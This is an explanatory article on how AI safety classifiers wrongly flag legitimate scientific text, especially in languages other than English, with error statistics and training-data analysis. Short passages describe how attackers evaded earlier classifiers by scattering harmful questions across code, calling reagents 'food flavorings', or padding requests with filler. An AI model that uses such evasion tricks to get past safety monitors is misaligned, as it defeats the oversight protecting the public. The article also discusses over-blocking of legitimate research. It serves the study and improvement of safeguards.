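# False positives of AI safety classifiers on scientific and technical text in languages other than English

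## Safety classifiers and their false positives

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or hazard classifier, is a model that scores how hazardous text is as it enters or leaves an AI system. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use classifiers to keep these models from helping anyone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Much work in biology, chemistry and computer security is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate research but could also help an attacker. Because both uses share a vocabulary, classifiers block some legitimate work along with the hazardous.

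A false positive is a legitimate text that a classifier flags as hazardous. These errors may be more common for scientists who write in languages other than English, or who send diagrams and chemical notation instead of prose. Whether they are cannot be determined from a company's overall block rate.

### What a classifier reads, and what follows a flag

The simplest kind of classifier reads only the request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly released classifier of this kind, from the company Astroware AI, that scores a prompt before the main model starts to answer. An output classifier reads the answer, often token by token (a token is a word or part of one) while the main model is still producing it, and can stop the answer partway through. An exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together. Probes compute a score from the main model's activations, the internal numbers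 it produces while processing the exchange.

Each of these classifiers returns a score. The developer sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores at or above it. Some classifiers return more than a score. HaloGuard, for example, gives a safe-or-unsafe verdict, the main policy category at issue, a confidence for that category and any other categories that apply. When Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, declines a request, it returns a category such as "bio" or "cyber" to the programmer who sent it. *Refusals and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, warns that beneficial life-science work can also trigger the "bio" category.

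The developer chooses what happens after a classifier flags an exchange. It may block the exchange, either before the answer starts or partway through. It may fall back to a less capable model, as Anthropic does when the biology classifier on its Fable 5 model flags a request. It may also queue the exchange for a human reviewer, or only log it. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests choosing among these responses by confidence, so that an application blocks a high-confidence cyberattack request but passes an uncertain request for regulated professional advice to a larger classifier or a person. The same false positive can therefore go unnoticed by the user or make them lose a whole conversation. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a programmer who meets a block must remove or rephrase the turn that caused it, or clear the history, or the refusals will continue.

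A model refusal differs from a classifier block in that the main model itself declines to answer, as it was trained to do. In Anthropic's documentation, a classifier's block returns a special stop code, while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. In Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5, however, both arrive under the same stop code, and a separate category field identifies the classifier. Many studies count the two together, which is easy to do when a researcher sends questions to a chatbot from outside and counts the ones it declines.

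Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had access to both the model and its classifiers, so in *Constitutional Classifiers* they could measure the effect of each separately. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. An outside tester would have seen a combined rate of about 7% and could have attributed all of it to the classifiers.

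### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 exchanges, 100 of them hazardous. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 exchanges, of which 100 are hazardous, and flags 90 of the hazardous exchanges and 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate exchanges that it flags, is 1%. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of hazardous exchanges that it fails to flag, here 10%. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90 of 189, or 48%. More than half of its flags are wrong despite the low false-positive rate because legitimate exchanges are so much more common. If only 10 of the 10,000 exchanges were hazardous, the same error rates would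 give 9 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, a precision of 8%.

Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous texts but also flags more legitimate ones. How well a single threshold works depends on calibration, which is how closely a classifier's scores match the true frequency of hazard. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of texts that score 0.8 are hazardous. If harmless Turkish texts get higher scores than the same texts in English, using one threshold for both languages can produce a higher false-positive rate in Turkish. To detect this, a tester needs parallel texts, which are versions of the same text in several languages. The language gap is the difference in an error rate between languages, measured on comparable texts at a stated threshold.

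False positives also differ in how close the flagged text is to a real hazard. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls a flagged legitimate text a boundary false positive if it shares its topic or vocabulary with hazardous text. An example would be a course that teaches laboratory staff to decontaminate a bench after a nerve-agent spill. A baseline false positive is a flagged ordinary text that is not close to any hazardous topic, such as a botanist's table of leaf measurements flagged because of its odd formatting.

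Developers need examples just on the safe side of a particular rule to fix boundary errors, and plenty of everyday text to fix baseline errors. HaloGuard's training corpus holds 602,769 boundary records, 216,137 everyday records and 440,545 harmful ones. The distinction is also useful for comparing languages. A classifier that wrongly flags virology equally often in German and English has a problem with the topic, while one that flags botany only in German has a problem with the language.

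This assumes that developers and scientists agree on what counts as legitimate, which they may not. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, which includes dual-use research. If the classifier blocks an honest virologist's request about dual-use research, the flag is correct under the company's definition but a false positive under a definition based only on whether the work was legitimate.

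### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers show how developers build such a system and report its errors. Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to restrict. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The chemical-weapons version of the constitution lists as harmful acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals in the most restricted schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It lists topics such as school laboratory procedures, water purification and the principles of chromatography as harmless.

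A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers translate and paraphrase this synthetic text and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. The developers train two classifiers on all this data, one for inputs and one for outputs. The output classifier updates its score at every token and stops the answer once the score passes the threshold.

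The input classifier's prompt template includes an instruction to flag any dialogue that is too obfuscated to understand or that tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language. This is meant to catch attackers who hide requests in code, but it also gives the classifier a reason to flag any text it can't read. The risk to an honest user therefore depends on how well the classifier reads that user's language or notation.

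The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and none found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. For the next version, the team wrote a much longer list of harmless categories and reset the thresholds. Synthetic attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or a net 19 conversations, an increase that Anthropic notes was not statistically significant.

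The successor came in January 2026. Attackers had learned to scatter a harmful question across a computer program, or to have the model refer to reagents as "food flavorings", so that a classifier looking at the request or the answer alone saw little wrong. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run. They recovered the cost by working in two stages. A cheap probe scores every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a costlier classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

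final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there only triggers a second check. In a month-long trial on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged and blocked 0.05%, so more than 99% of escalations did not lead to a block.

Cunningham and colleagues found during development that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did, though they give no figure. The second stage should correct many of these errors, but the probe carries slightly more than half the weight in the final score, so some false positives may remain.

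### Why 0.05% of traffic is not an error rate for biology

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two different measures when it reports an 87% drop in refusals on harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in 5,000 conversations, under rules about chemical weapons only. The 0.05% is the share of all production queries that the system flagged over a month, under rules that also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% of production traffic for their own rebuild of the older design, and from that baseline the drop is about a third. Two intermediate designs, the exchange classifier alone and a two-stage system without a probe, blocked slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

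Whichever comparison one prefers, 0.05% is a share of all traffic. Its numerator includes correct blocks as well as wrong ones. That matters little for the overall rate, since even if every block were wrong, the false-positive rate across all legitimate traffic would still be about 0.05%. The denominator is the real trouble, because it holds every recipe, essay and spreadsheet formula that anyone asked about. An overall rate is an average of the rates in each group of users, weighted by the group's share of traffic:

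overall rate = sum over groups of (share of traffic × rate in the group)

A group with a tiny share can have a terrible rate and barely move the total. The chemical-weapons system of Sharma and colleagues shows how far the rates can spread:

| Legitimate material | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 1.50% flagged |
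| Users' chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% blocked, beyond the model's own refusals |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% flagged |

The classifier system flagged more than one in four expert-level GPQA chemistry questions, although its effect on the average user was too small to distinguish from chance. Both tests are in English, so their results concern scientific content and don't show how language affects false positives. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high GPQA rate to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at equal robustness to attack. This explanation gives some reason to expect more false positives in languages a classifier reads poorly, but neither test measured this.

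A low overall block rate can hide a much higher rate for a small language group. Suppose the system handles a million exchanges and blocks 500 of them, which matches the published rate of 0.05%. Suppose also that 1,000 of the million are about biology in languages other than English, and that the system wrongly blocks 20% of those. That group would account for 200 blocks, or 40% of the total, but only 0.1% of the traffic. The other 999,000 exchanges would account for the remaining 300 blocks, a rate of 0.03%. The rate for the biology exchanges would be more than 600 times as high.

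Fixing the fault would lower the overall rate only from 0.05% to 0.03%. If the fault doubled, so that the system blocked 40% of this group's work, the rate would rise to 0.07%, about what Cunningham and colleagues report for the older design. If the group sent only 500 of the million exchanges, the system could block every one of them and the overall rate could still be 0.05%.

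## How training data makes a classifier's errors depend on language

A classifier learns to distinguish hazardous text from legitimate text using labelled examples, most of which are originally in English. Developers then produce examples in other languages largely by machine translation. If translation drops, softens or adds text in only the hazardous examples or only the legitimate ones, the classifier learns a different distinction in that language. HaloGuard 1.0, Astroware's open classifier for prompts, is a useful case because its developers published the composition of its training data, an early mistake and the remaining error rates.

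### From English prompts to 46 languages

HaloGuard's constitution has 2,940 narrow subcategories, such as the choice of accelerants for arson. For each harmful subcategory, a language model writes a pair of English prompts, one harmful and one benign. The benign prompt keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but changes the purpose. For example, a benign question about accelerants might come from someone reading a fire investigator's report. Because "accelerant" and "ignition point" then occur in both harmful and benign prompts, the words alone do little to help the classifier tell the prompts apart.

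The developers translate each harmful prompt and its twin into 46 languages. They use different models for different language groups, such as Qwen for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the Indic languages, and Grok for the European and Southeast Asian ones. Jailbreak-style rewrites are only in English, while translated prompts get only mechanical variations, such as a JSON wrapper or Base64 encoding. Each translation is in a single language, so the data only partly covers prompts that mix Hindi with English.

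Automatic filters then remove bad translations, and a last step merges everything into one corpus. In an early merge, safe translated prompts made up 65.6% of the pool, and the classifier missed more of the harmful prompts in English. The developers responded by capping every language except English at eight records per subcategory. The released corpus is 37.3% English records, 44.7% safe translations and 18.0% harmful translations.

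In the published counts for *HaloGuard 1.0*, harmful prompts make up 45.4% of the English records but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones, 28.7% of the Indic ones and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a ratio of roughly one harmful prompt per safe prompt in each language and attributes any imbalance solely to translation models refusing harmful text. But losing a fifth of the harmful prompts from an even split would still leave 44%, so most of the shortfall must have another cause, presumably safe records that the developers added separately.

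### The script shortcut

A classifier trained only on English missed many more harmful prompts in translation than in English, so HaloGuard's developers added translated harmful prompts to the training data for an early version. They added no translated safe prompts. Every Chinese text in the training data was therefore hazardous, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of hazard. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

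Bayes' rule shows why the classifier would learn this. For a classifier that fits its training data well:

odds of hazard = (harmful texts ÷ legitimate texts in that language) × evidence from the wording

In the released English data, the ratio in brackets is about 0.83, so the wording decides most cases. The early Chinese data contained no legitimate texts, so the ratio's denominator was zero. The ratio therefore had no upper limit, and no wording, however harmless, could offset it. Adding the benign twins in every language brings the ratio back to an ordinary value.

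The same thing happens with topics. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a successor that reads the main model's answers instead of the prompts. In one experiment, they relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false-positive rate halved, but the miss rate rose by 17 percentage points because the classifier started treating whole topics as safe.

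A false positive on a harmless sentence does not prove that the script caused it, because a classifier may also flag similar sentences in English. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates detectors of prompt injection, the hiding of instructions for an AI system inside a document or web page. One detector flagged two of five plain English sentences like "The weather is nice today". A tester who had tried only the Chinese versions might well have blamed the language.

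### What translation loses

Equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts are not enough if the translations are poor. Safety data is unusually hard to translate because many capable models refuse to translate harmful prompts. HaloGuard's developers typically lost 5% to 20% of harmful prompts per language to these refusals, and more in languages with little training data.

Other teams have also found that language models sometimes refuse to translate text. For *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta and two universities used Llama 3.1 8B to translate toxic comments from 17 languages into English. The model refused some of them, at rates that varied by language, and extra training on translation lowered the rate in every language. Refusals can also depend on the target language. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports an English sentence about an apartment exploding when an official arrived, which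 a model translated correctly into Polish but blocked when asked for Czech. The models in that test, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, are now old. But the sentence was harmless, so a developer who relies on such a translator can lose the harmless counterparts of harmful prompts as well as the harmful prompts themselves.

The effect on a language depends on whether it loses more harmful prompts or more benign twins. If it loses more harmful prompts, the ratio in the formula falls and the classifier should become more lenient in that language. If it loses more benign twins, the classifier trains on fewer examples of legitimate text about dangerous topics, and boundary false positives should rise. HaloGuard's developers report losses only for harmful prompts and don't break them down by subject, so it is unclear whether chemistry and biology lost more than other topics.

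A refusal can also be mistaken for a translation and included in the training data. HaloGuard's first filter searched for English refusal phrases and missed a refusal in Swahili, which entered the corpus with a harmless label. The replacement compares a numerical representation of each translation's meaning with those of 16 standard refusals and drops any translation with a similarity above 0.72. In the developers' tests, real refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61. Such filters can work better in some languages than in others. When annotators for *Translate, then Detect* checked small samples of what a different detector had labelled as refusals, all the German and Thai cases were real, but only 40% of those in Levantine Arabic were.

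Conventional translation software can get around language models' refusals to translate unsafe text. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes sending every unsafe text to Google's translation service, which seldom refuses, and the rest to a language model. The translations were used to teach a chatbot when to refuse. Using this method for classifier data would be risky, because each translator's style would reveal the label. Lenin and colleagues had a similar problem in English when different models wrote the safe and unsafe halves of their pairs. The classifier's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average score on six outside benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of that difference to the classifier having learned to recognise which model wrote a text.

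In another of HaloGuard's filters, a second model checks that a translated harmful prompt still asks for the same thing. The developers skip this check for harmless prompts because a softened benign request is still benign. The label stays correct, but the example may become less useful for training. For example, a translator might turn a question about nerve-agent decontamination into a vague one about laboratory cleaning, removing the technical vocabulary that the example was meant to teach the classifier to accept. The developers warn that benign prompts that are too generic don't teach the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. If weaker translators soften prompts more, false positives near that boundary would become more common in the languages they handle worst, though nobody has tested this on HaloGuard's data.

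Translators also tend to turn terse, slangy questions into polished, formal sentences. The classifier may then treat register as a clue to the label, or may not be exposed to the way people really type until after release. HaloGuard's pipeline requires the translator to identify the register before translating and forbids it to "improve" the text. Another remedy is to train on text that people originally wrote in the language. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 17 languages on 1.47 million machine-translated examples and 0.43 million from real conversations. Leaving out the real conversations hurt one of their two larger models on most benchmarks but had mixed effects on the other.

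It is less clear how much ordinary translation errors matter. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes filtering translated data for a multilingual guard model and suggests that the most damaging error may be one that changes whether a text is safe. Kumar and colleagues removed low-quality translations from their training data and found no consistent benefit.

The filters begin to fail in the languages with the least data. About 27% of one model's Yoruba output was repetitive text. In a trial on Amharic, the model that checks intent rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that manual review found accurate. HaloGuard's developers therefore switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so the data for these languages went through fewer checks than the rest.

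### HaloGuard's error rates by language

HaloGuard's developers measured the result on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark that Kumar and colleagues built by translating English test conversations. It contains parallel versions of about 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages. The prompts cover general safety topics such as crime and hate speech, so the rates below provide some evidence about the effect of language but very little about scientific text. "0.8B" and "4B" refer to the versions of HaloGuard with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters.

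| Languages | False positives, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | Misses, 0.8B | Misses, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| European (labelled "European / Semitic") | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic (labelled "Arabic-script") | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Hindi (labelled "Indic") | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
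| Thai (labelled "Southeast Asian") | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| Reported average | 23.9% | 19.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |

The discussion in *HaloGuard 1.0* makes the gap look wider than it is. It sets these rates beside an English false-positive rate of 4.3% for the smaller model and concludes that Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic users face about five times the English rate. But the 4.3% comes from seven other benchmarks, all in English. On the same prompts the English rate is 22.1%, so those languages come out level with English, and the European languages do better than English. (For the 4B model the comparison is shakier still, since its English rate appears as 2.4%, 3.5% and 4.7% in different places.)

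The remaining large gaps are in Hindi, where the smaller model's false positive rate is 46 percentage points higher than in English, and Thai, where it is 41 points higher. The larger model makes fewer false positives in every language, but its rate falls proportionally more in English than in Hindi or Thai. As a result, its Hindi rate is nearly four times its English rate, compared with three times for the smaller model.

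The group names mislead too. HaloGuard's training data covers eight Indic and six Southeast Asian languages, and a reader would naturally take 68.5% as the rate for all eight. PolyGuardPrompts includes only Hindi from the one group and only Thai from the other. The arithmetic confirms that the table covers these 17 languages. Counting three languages for the Chinese-Japanese-Korean row, ten for the European row and one for each of the others gives the reported average exactly:

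(22.1 + 10 × 16.2 + 3 × 22.5 + 22.9 + 68.5 + 62.7) ÷ 17 = 23.9

The same calculation gives the larger model's average of 19.2%. Lenin and colleagues, who use the same group names for their own results, also state that "Indic" means Hindi and "Southeast Asian" means Thai. HaloGuard's false-positive rates for Bengali, Tamil, Vietnamese and Indonesian are therefore unknown, as are those for all seven African languages in its training data.

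The developers suspect that the script shortcut has partly survived, which would explain the results for Hindi and Thai. If so, its effect should also appear in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, but it barely does when they are compared with the proper English figure. The developers also blame a lack of data, stating that the Hindi and Thai groups have the smallest shares of harmful prompts. By their own counts, however, the European, Arabic-script and Chinese-Japanese-Korean groups all have smaller shares. In any case, a shortage of harmful prompts should produce misses more than false positives.

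The amount of training data also explains little of the difference between languages. The Indic and European groups both average about 16,500 records per language, although Hindi may differ from its group's average. No translator stands out as the cause, since Qwen translated both the Hindi and the Chinese data, and Grok translated both the Thai and the European data.

The base model remains a possible cause. HaloGuard is built on Qwen3.5, a general language model, and may inherit weaker performance in Hindi and Thai from it. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 starts from the same model but was trained on Kumar and colleagues' data. It also has its highest false-positive rates in Hindi and Thai, though they are far lower than HaloGuard's. Translation errors in the benchmark could also contribute, but when Kumar and colleagues had speakers of each language check a sample of 50 texts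 from their training and test data, the safe or harmful label was nearly always still correct after translation. Training another base model on HaloGuard's data would help show whether the base model contributes to the errors.

The classifier flags more safe texts and misses more harmful ones in Hindi and Thai than in English. This means it is worse at telling the two apart in these languages, not simply that it gives every text a higher score. A separate threshold for Hindi could reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

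### Longer texts and extra tokens

HaloGuard accepts at most 1,200 tokens at a time. Its translated training prompts have a median length of 51 tokens and a maximum of 553. A ten-page protocol in Korean is therefore longer than any translated prompt in its training data, and too long to process in a single input.

For long inputs the developers propose a sliding window, mainly for monitoring after the fact. The classifier reads overlapping stretches of the text one by one, and a single flagged stretch flags the whole. This stops an attacker from hiding a harmful request behind pages of filler, but it also gives an innocent document many chances to trigger an error. If each window has a false-positive rate p and the errors are independent, the rate for a text of N windows is:

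1 − (1 − p)^N

An error rate of 0.1% per window becomes about 1% over 10 windows and 2% over 20. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives an example from prompt-injection detection in which a 2,000-word document is split into 402 small windows, so an error rate of 1% per window would flag 98% of harmless documents of that length. In the paper's experiments, false positives at a fixed threshold rose with document length. *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests several prompt-injection detectors on long documents, finds that splitting a text into smaller segments raises false positives and lowers misses.

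Windows from one document share a subject and a style, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that misjudges one page of a virology manual will probably misjudge the next. The formula then overstates the rate for the whole document, which could lie anywhere between p and the formula's result.

Language affects the classifier's errors because the classifier measures its windows in tokens, and the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) defines a language's premium as the average ratio of its token count to the English count over translated sentence pairs, and finds the highest premiums among languages with few speakers and non-Latin scripts. Script doesn't fully explain the differences. According to *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), GPT-4o's tokenizer (the program that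 splits text into tokens) produces 1.56 times as many tokens for technical teaching material in Bengali as in English, and 2.37 times as many in Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet. *The African Language Tax* (2026) finds a median ratio of 1.88 across African languages, from 1.35 for Hausa to 8.92 for N'Ko, a West African written language with its own script.

Some of these gaps in tokenization have narrowed. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-2's 2019 tokenizer split the average Hindi word into 7.5 tokens, whereas Gemma 3's encodes nearly three Thai characters per token. Indic and Eastern European languages still take more tokens per word than English, French or German.

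Suppose that an English report runs to 6,000 tokens, and that a classifier reads it in windows of 1,024 tokens that advance by 512, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per window. Under the independence assumption, the published ratios would have this effect on translations of the report:

| Language | Tokens relative to English | Windows | Chance of a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 11 | 1.1% |
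| Bengali | 1.56 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 27 | 2.7% |
| N'Ko | 8.92 | 104 | 9.9% |

The classifier in this example has a language gap even though it is equally accurate on every window in every language. For most languages, the gap is small compared with HaloGuard's gaps in Hindi and Thai. It would not affect a short question that fits in one window.

Output classifiers could have a related problem. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer when three tokens in a row score at least 0.675, so that a single stray score doesn't cut it off. Three tokens cover two or three words in English, but they would cover half a word or less in Amharic, which most of the tokenizers in *The African Language Tax* split into 6 to 10 tokens per word. The classifier would then stop an Amharic answer on less evidence, and a long answer would give it more chances to do so.

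All of this is still a prediction, because nobody appears to have measured how a language's token count affects a safety classifier's false-positive rate. Studies of tokenizers measure token counts and costs but don't run a classifier, and studies of document length don't compare languages. Plotting false positives against token counts wouldn't settle the question, because the languages that need the most tokens also tend to have the least training data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) encounters the same overlap in comparing a chatbot's internal representation of its assistant role across 30 languages. A language's share of the web still predicted the differences after the analysis controlled for token counts. A study of false positives would need the same kind of control, or parallel documents of several lengths so that it could compare short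 and long texts within each language.

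## Measured false-positive rates by language

HaloGuard flags far more safe prompts in Hindi and Thai than in English, but it is a single classifier with an unusual training history. Comparable results from other classifiers would help show whether those languages are hard to screen or the fault lies with HaloGuard. Few published tests provide them, because most report either one false-positive rate for all languages together or a combined score per language that doesn't separate out false positives. The tests also use general safety prompts on subjects such as hate speech and crime, not scientific text.

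### Five classifiers in eleven languages

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five openly available classifiers on the same kinds of harmless text in eleven languages. The test sentences come from HateCheck and its multilingual successor, two public collections that native-speaking experts wrote or checked. For each language, 882 to 973 sentences are harmless but resemble hate speech, such as those that mention a minority group, quote a hateful remark to condemn it, or swear without attacking anyone. A flag on one of these is a boundary false positive. Another 138 to 145 sentences per language express implicit hate, meaning hostility without a slur, a swear word or an open insult.

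Three of the five systems are modern guard models. Two are versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, whose developers report coverage of 119 languages. The third is PolyGuard, the 17-language classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained. The guards scored all the implicit hate, but they are slow to run, so in most languages they scored only a random sample of at least 418 harmless sentences.

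| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Italian | 26.1% | 11.4% | 59.1% | 1.4% |
| Dutch | 25.1% | 10.0% | 58.9% | 2.1% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
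| Portuguese | 25.6% | 12.3% | 63.6% | 3.6% |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi (in Latin script) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

English ranks sixth of the eleven languages in the Qwen3Guard-8B column. The choice of classifier matters much more than the language. In English, PolyGuard's false-positive rate is 34 percentage points higher than Qwen3Guard-8B's, while each classifier's rate varies by only 11 or 12 points across languages. The rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. Qwen3Guard can label a text "Safe", "Controversial" or "Unsafe", and the table counts only "Unsafe". When Sabadin and colleagues also counted "Controversial" for the smaller Qwen3Guard, its false-positive rate rose from 40–50% to 78–85% in every language except Hindi, where it reached 68%.

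These rates are much higher than most users would experience, partly because the test falls outside the guards' intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. In the test, each guard received a bare sentence as if a user had typed it, and PolyGuard received it with an empty answer attached.

The collections match by type of sentence but are not translations of each other, so a difference in rates between languages may come from how the sentences were written. The English set also includes reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, which the other sets lack. The French labels are doubtful, because native French annotators judged 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged fewer of them, 30.3%.

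The two simpler systems show wider gaps. A list of offensive words flags 52.7% of harmless sentences in English, 13.6% in Polish and 4.3% in Arabic. English has the highest rate because the list covers English best. A toxicity classifier flags 39.1% of harmless sentences in Dutch and 61.8% in Mandarin. Its typical score for a harmless sentence is 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, yet it applies the same threshold of 0.5 to both. This trained model shows the calibration problem that a single threshold for all languages can cause.

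### Few false positives can mean poor understanding

Romanised Hindi, meaning Hindi in Latin letters, has the lowest false-positive rate in both columns of the table, but this doesn't show that the guards treat Hindi speakers best. Qwen3Guard-8B also misses 77.1% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi, against 8.6% in English. It flags little romanised Hindi, harmful or not, because it can't interpret the text.

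The word list is the extreme case because it flags none of the sentences, harmless or hateful. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, so they match nothing written in Latin letters. Sabadin and colleagues mainly warn that a false-positive rate means little without the miss rate for the same language.

They also measure understanding without relying on a threshold, by counting how often a classifier scores a hateful sentence above a harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Qwen3Guard-8B gets 0.84 in English but 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi. PolyGuard gets 0.87, 0.59 and 0.54, although Arabic and Hindi are both among its training languages. Individual native speakers who labelled the sentences reached a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so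 the sentences are readable.

Going from the small Qwen3Guard to the 8B version raises the average score in the other nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but the score rises only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stays at 0.54 in romanised Hindi.

A high miss rate can affect honest users, because a developer who discovers the misses may lower the threshold for flagging text in that language. If a classifier separates hateful from harmless text barely better than chance, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the hateful sentences will also flag nearly as large a share of the harmless ones. The low false-positive rate in romanised Hindi would disappear if the developer lowered the threshold enough to catch most hateful sentences.

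### How chance widens a gap

Reports on multilingual safety often give the difference between the best and the worst language. That difference is biased upwards, because some language has to come last even when the classifier treats all of them alike. Suppose a classifier's true false-positive rate is 10% in each of ten languages and a tester tries 100 harmless texts in each. By luck alone it will flag about 5 texts in one language and about 15 in another. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, the expected gap in this case is 9.2 percentage points. A textbook approximation for the spread of a set of noisy estimates gives the same answer:

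expected gap ≈ d × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a classifier has the same false-positive rate p in every language, the measured rates will still differ by chance. The expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is about d√(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of texts per language and d is a constant that grows with the number of languages: 1.13 for two, 3.08 for ten and 3.73 for twenty. With ten languages, p = 0.1 and n = 100, the square root is 3 percentage points, so the expected gap is 3.08 × 3, or about 9.2 points. To halve the gap, a tester needs four times as many texts.

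| Languages compared | 50 texts each | 100 texts each | 200 texts each | 400 texts each | 800 texts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The table gives the expected gap in percentage points when every language has a true error rate of 10%.

The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data many times at random and measuring how much the result varies, works badly for the gap between the highest and lowest false-positive rates across languages. This gap can't be negative, so in the simulations the bootstrap's range never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 percentage points, a range that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

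Sabadin and colleagues propose a permutation test instead. The tester pools all the outcomes, flagged or not flagged, and randomly reassigns them to the languages, giving each language as many as it had before. Any gap between languages after this shuffle is due to chance. Repeating the shuffle thousands of times shows how large a gap to expect if language makes no difference, and how often chance alone produces one as large as the observed gap.

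They also want each language's rate reported with its number of texts and a Wilson interval, a range for the true rate that works for small samples and for rates near zero:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

If a classifier flags none of 100 harmless texts, for instance, the interval runs from 0% to 3.7%, so its true false-positive rate could still be almost 4%.

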